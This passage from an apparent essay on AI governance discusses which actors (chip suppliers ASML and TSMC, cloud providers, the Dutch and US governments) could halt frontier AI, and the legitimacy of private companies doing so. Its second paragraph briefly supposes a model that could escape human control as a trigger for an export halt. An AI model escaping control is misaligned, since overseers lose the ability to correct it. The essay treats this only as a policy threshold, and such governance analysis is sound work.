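Adding actors who could stop AI thus makes a wrongful halt more likely in the first model and a necessary halt less likely in the second. Which effect matters more depends mostly on how much a halt would cost the actor. ASML or TSMC would lose so much money that reluctance seems a far greater problem than eagerness. In two years of record orders, no supplier has shown signs of being about to stop. The curse is more relevant to measures that cost little and attract little attention, such as a cloud provider refusing one customer.

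Actors could reduce both risks by deciding in advance who should act and on what evidence. The Dutch and American governments might agree, for example, to suspend EUV exports if independent testers found that a model could escape human control. Neither government would then have to guess whether the other would act, and a worried minister could not start the halt alone.

### Private power

Many people would object to a company stopping AI even if it was right about the danger. ProMarket mocks a planned alliance of technology companies as "AI Avengers" who would protect civilisation, without government oversight, from a risk they had created. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In the dispute over Anthropic's two limits, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of wanting to "personally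 control the US Military".

A democratic government has a better claim to decide than a company, but not a complete one. If the Dutch cabinet halted ASML's exports, billions of people in other countries might lose useful medicine or be safer, but only Dutch voters could remove that cabinet. The United States government already decides which countries may buy the best chips, and people in those countries have no vote in its elections either.

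The objection is strongest when a company uses its position to dictate terms to others. If ASML refused to sell machines until Congress passed a law that ASML had chosen, it would be claiming a power over Americans that nobody had given it. Deciding to make fewer machines is closer to an ordinary business decision, although the effects could be just as large. A company could defend either choice more easily if it published its reasons, set an end date and accepted a government's right to overrule it.

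Private companies also decide how fast AI grows when they keep selling. TSMC's cautious budgets in 2023 and 2024 limited the supply of chips two years later, and its much larger budgets now will increase it. Voters approved neither set of budgets, and few people questioned TSMC's right to set them.
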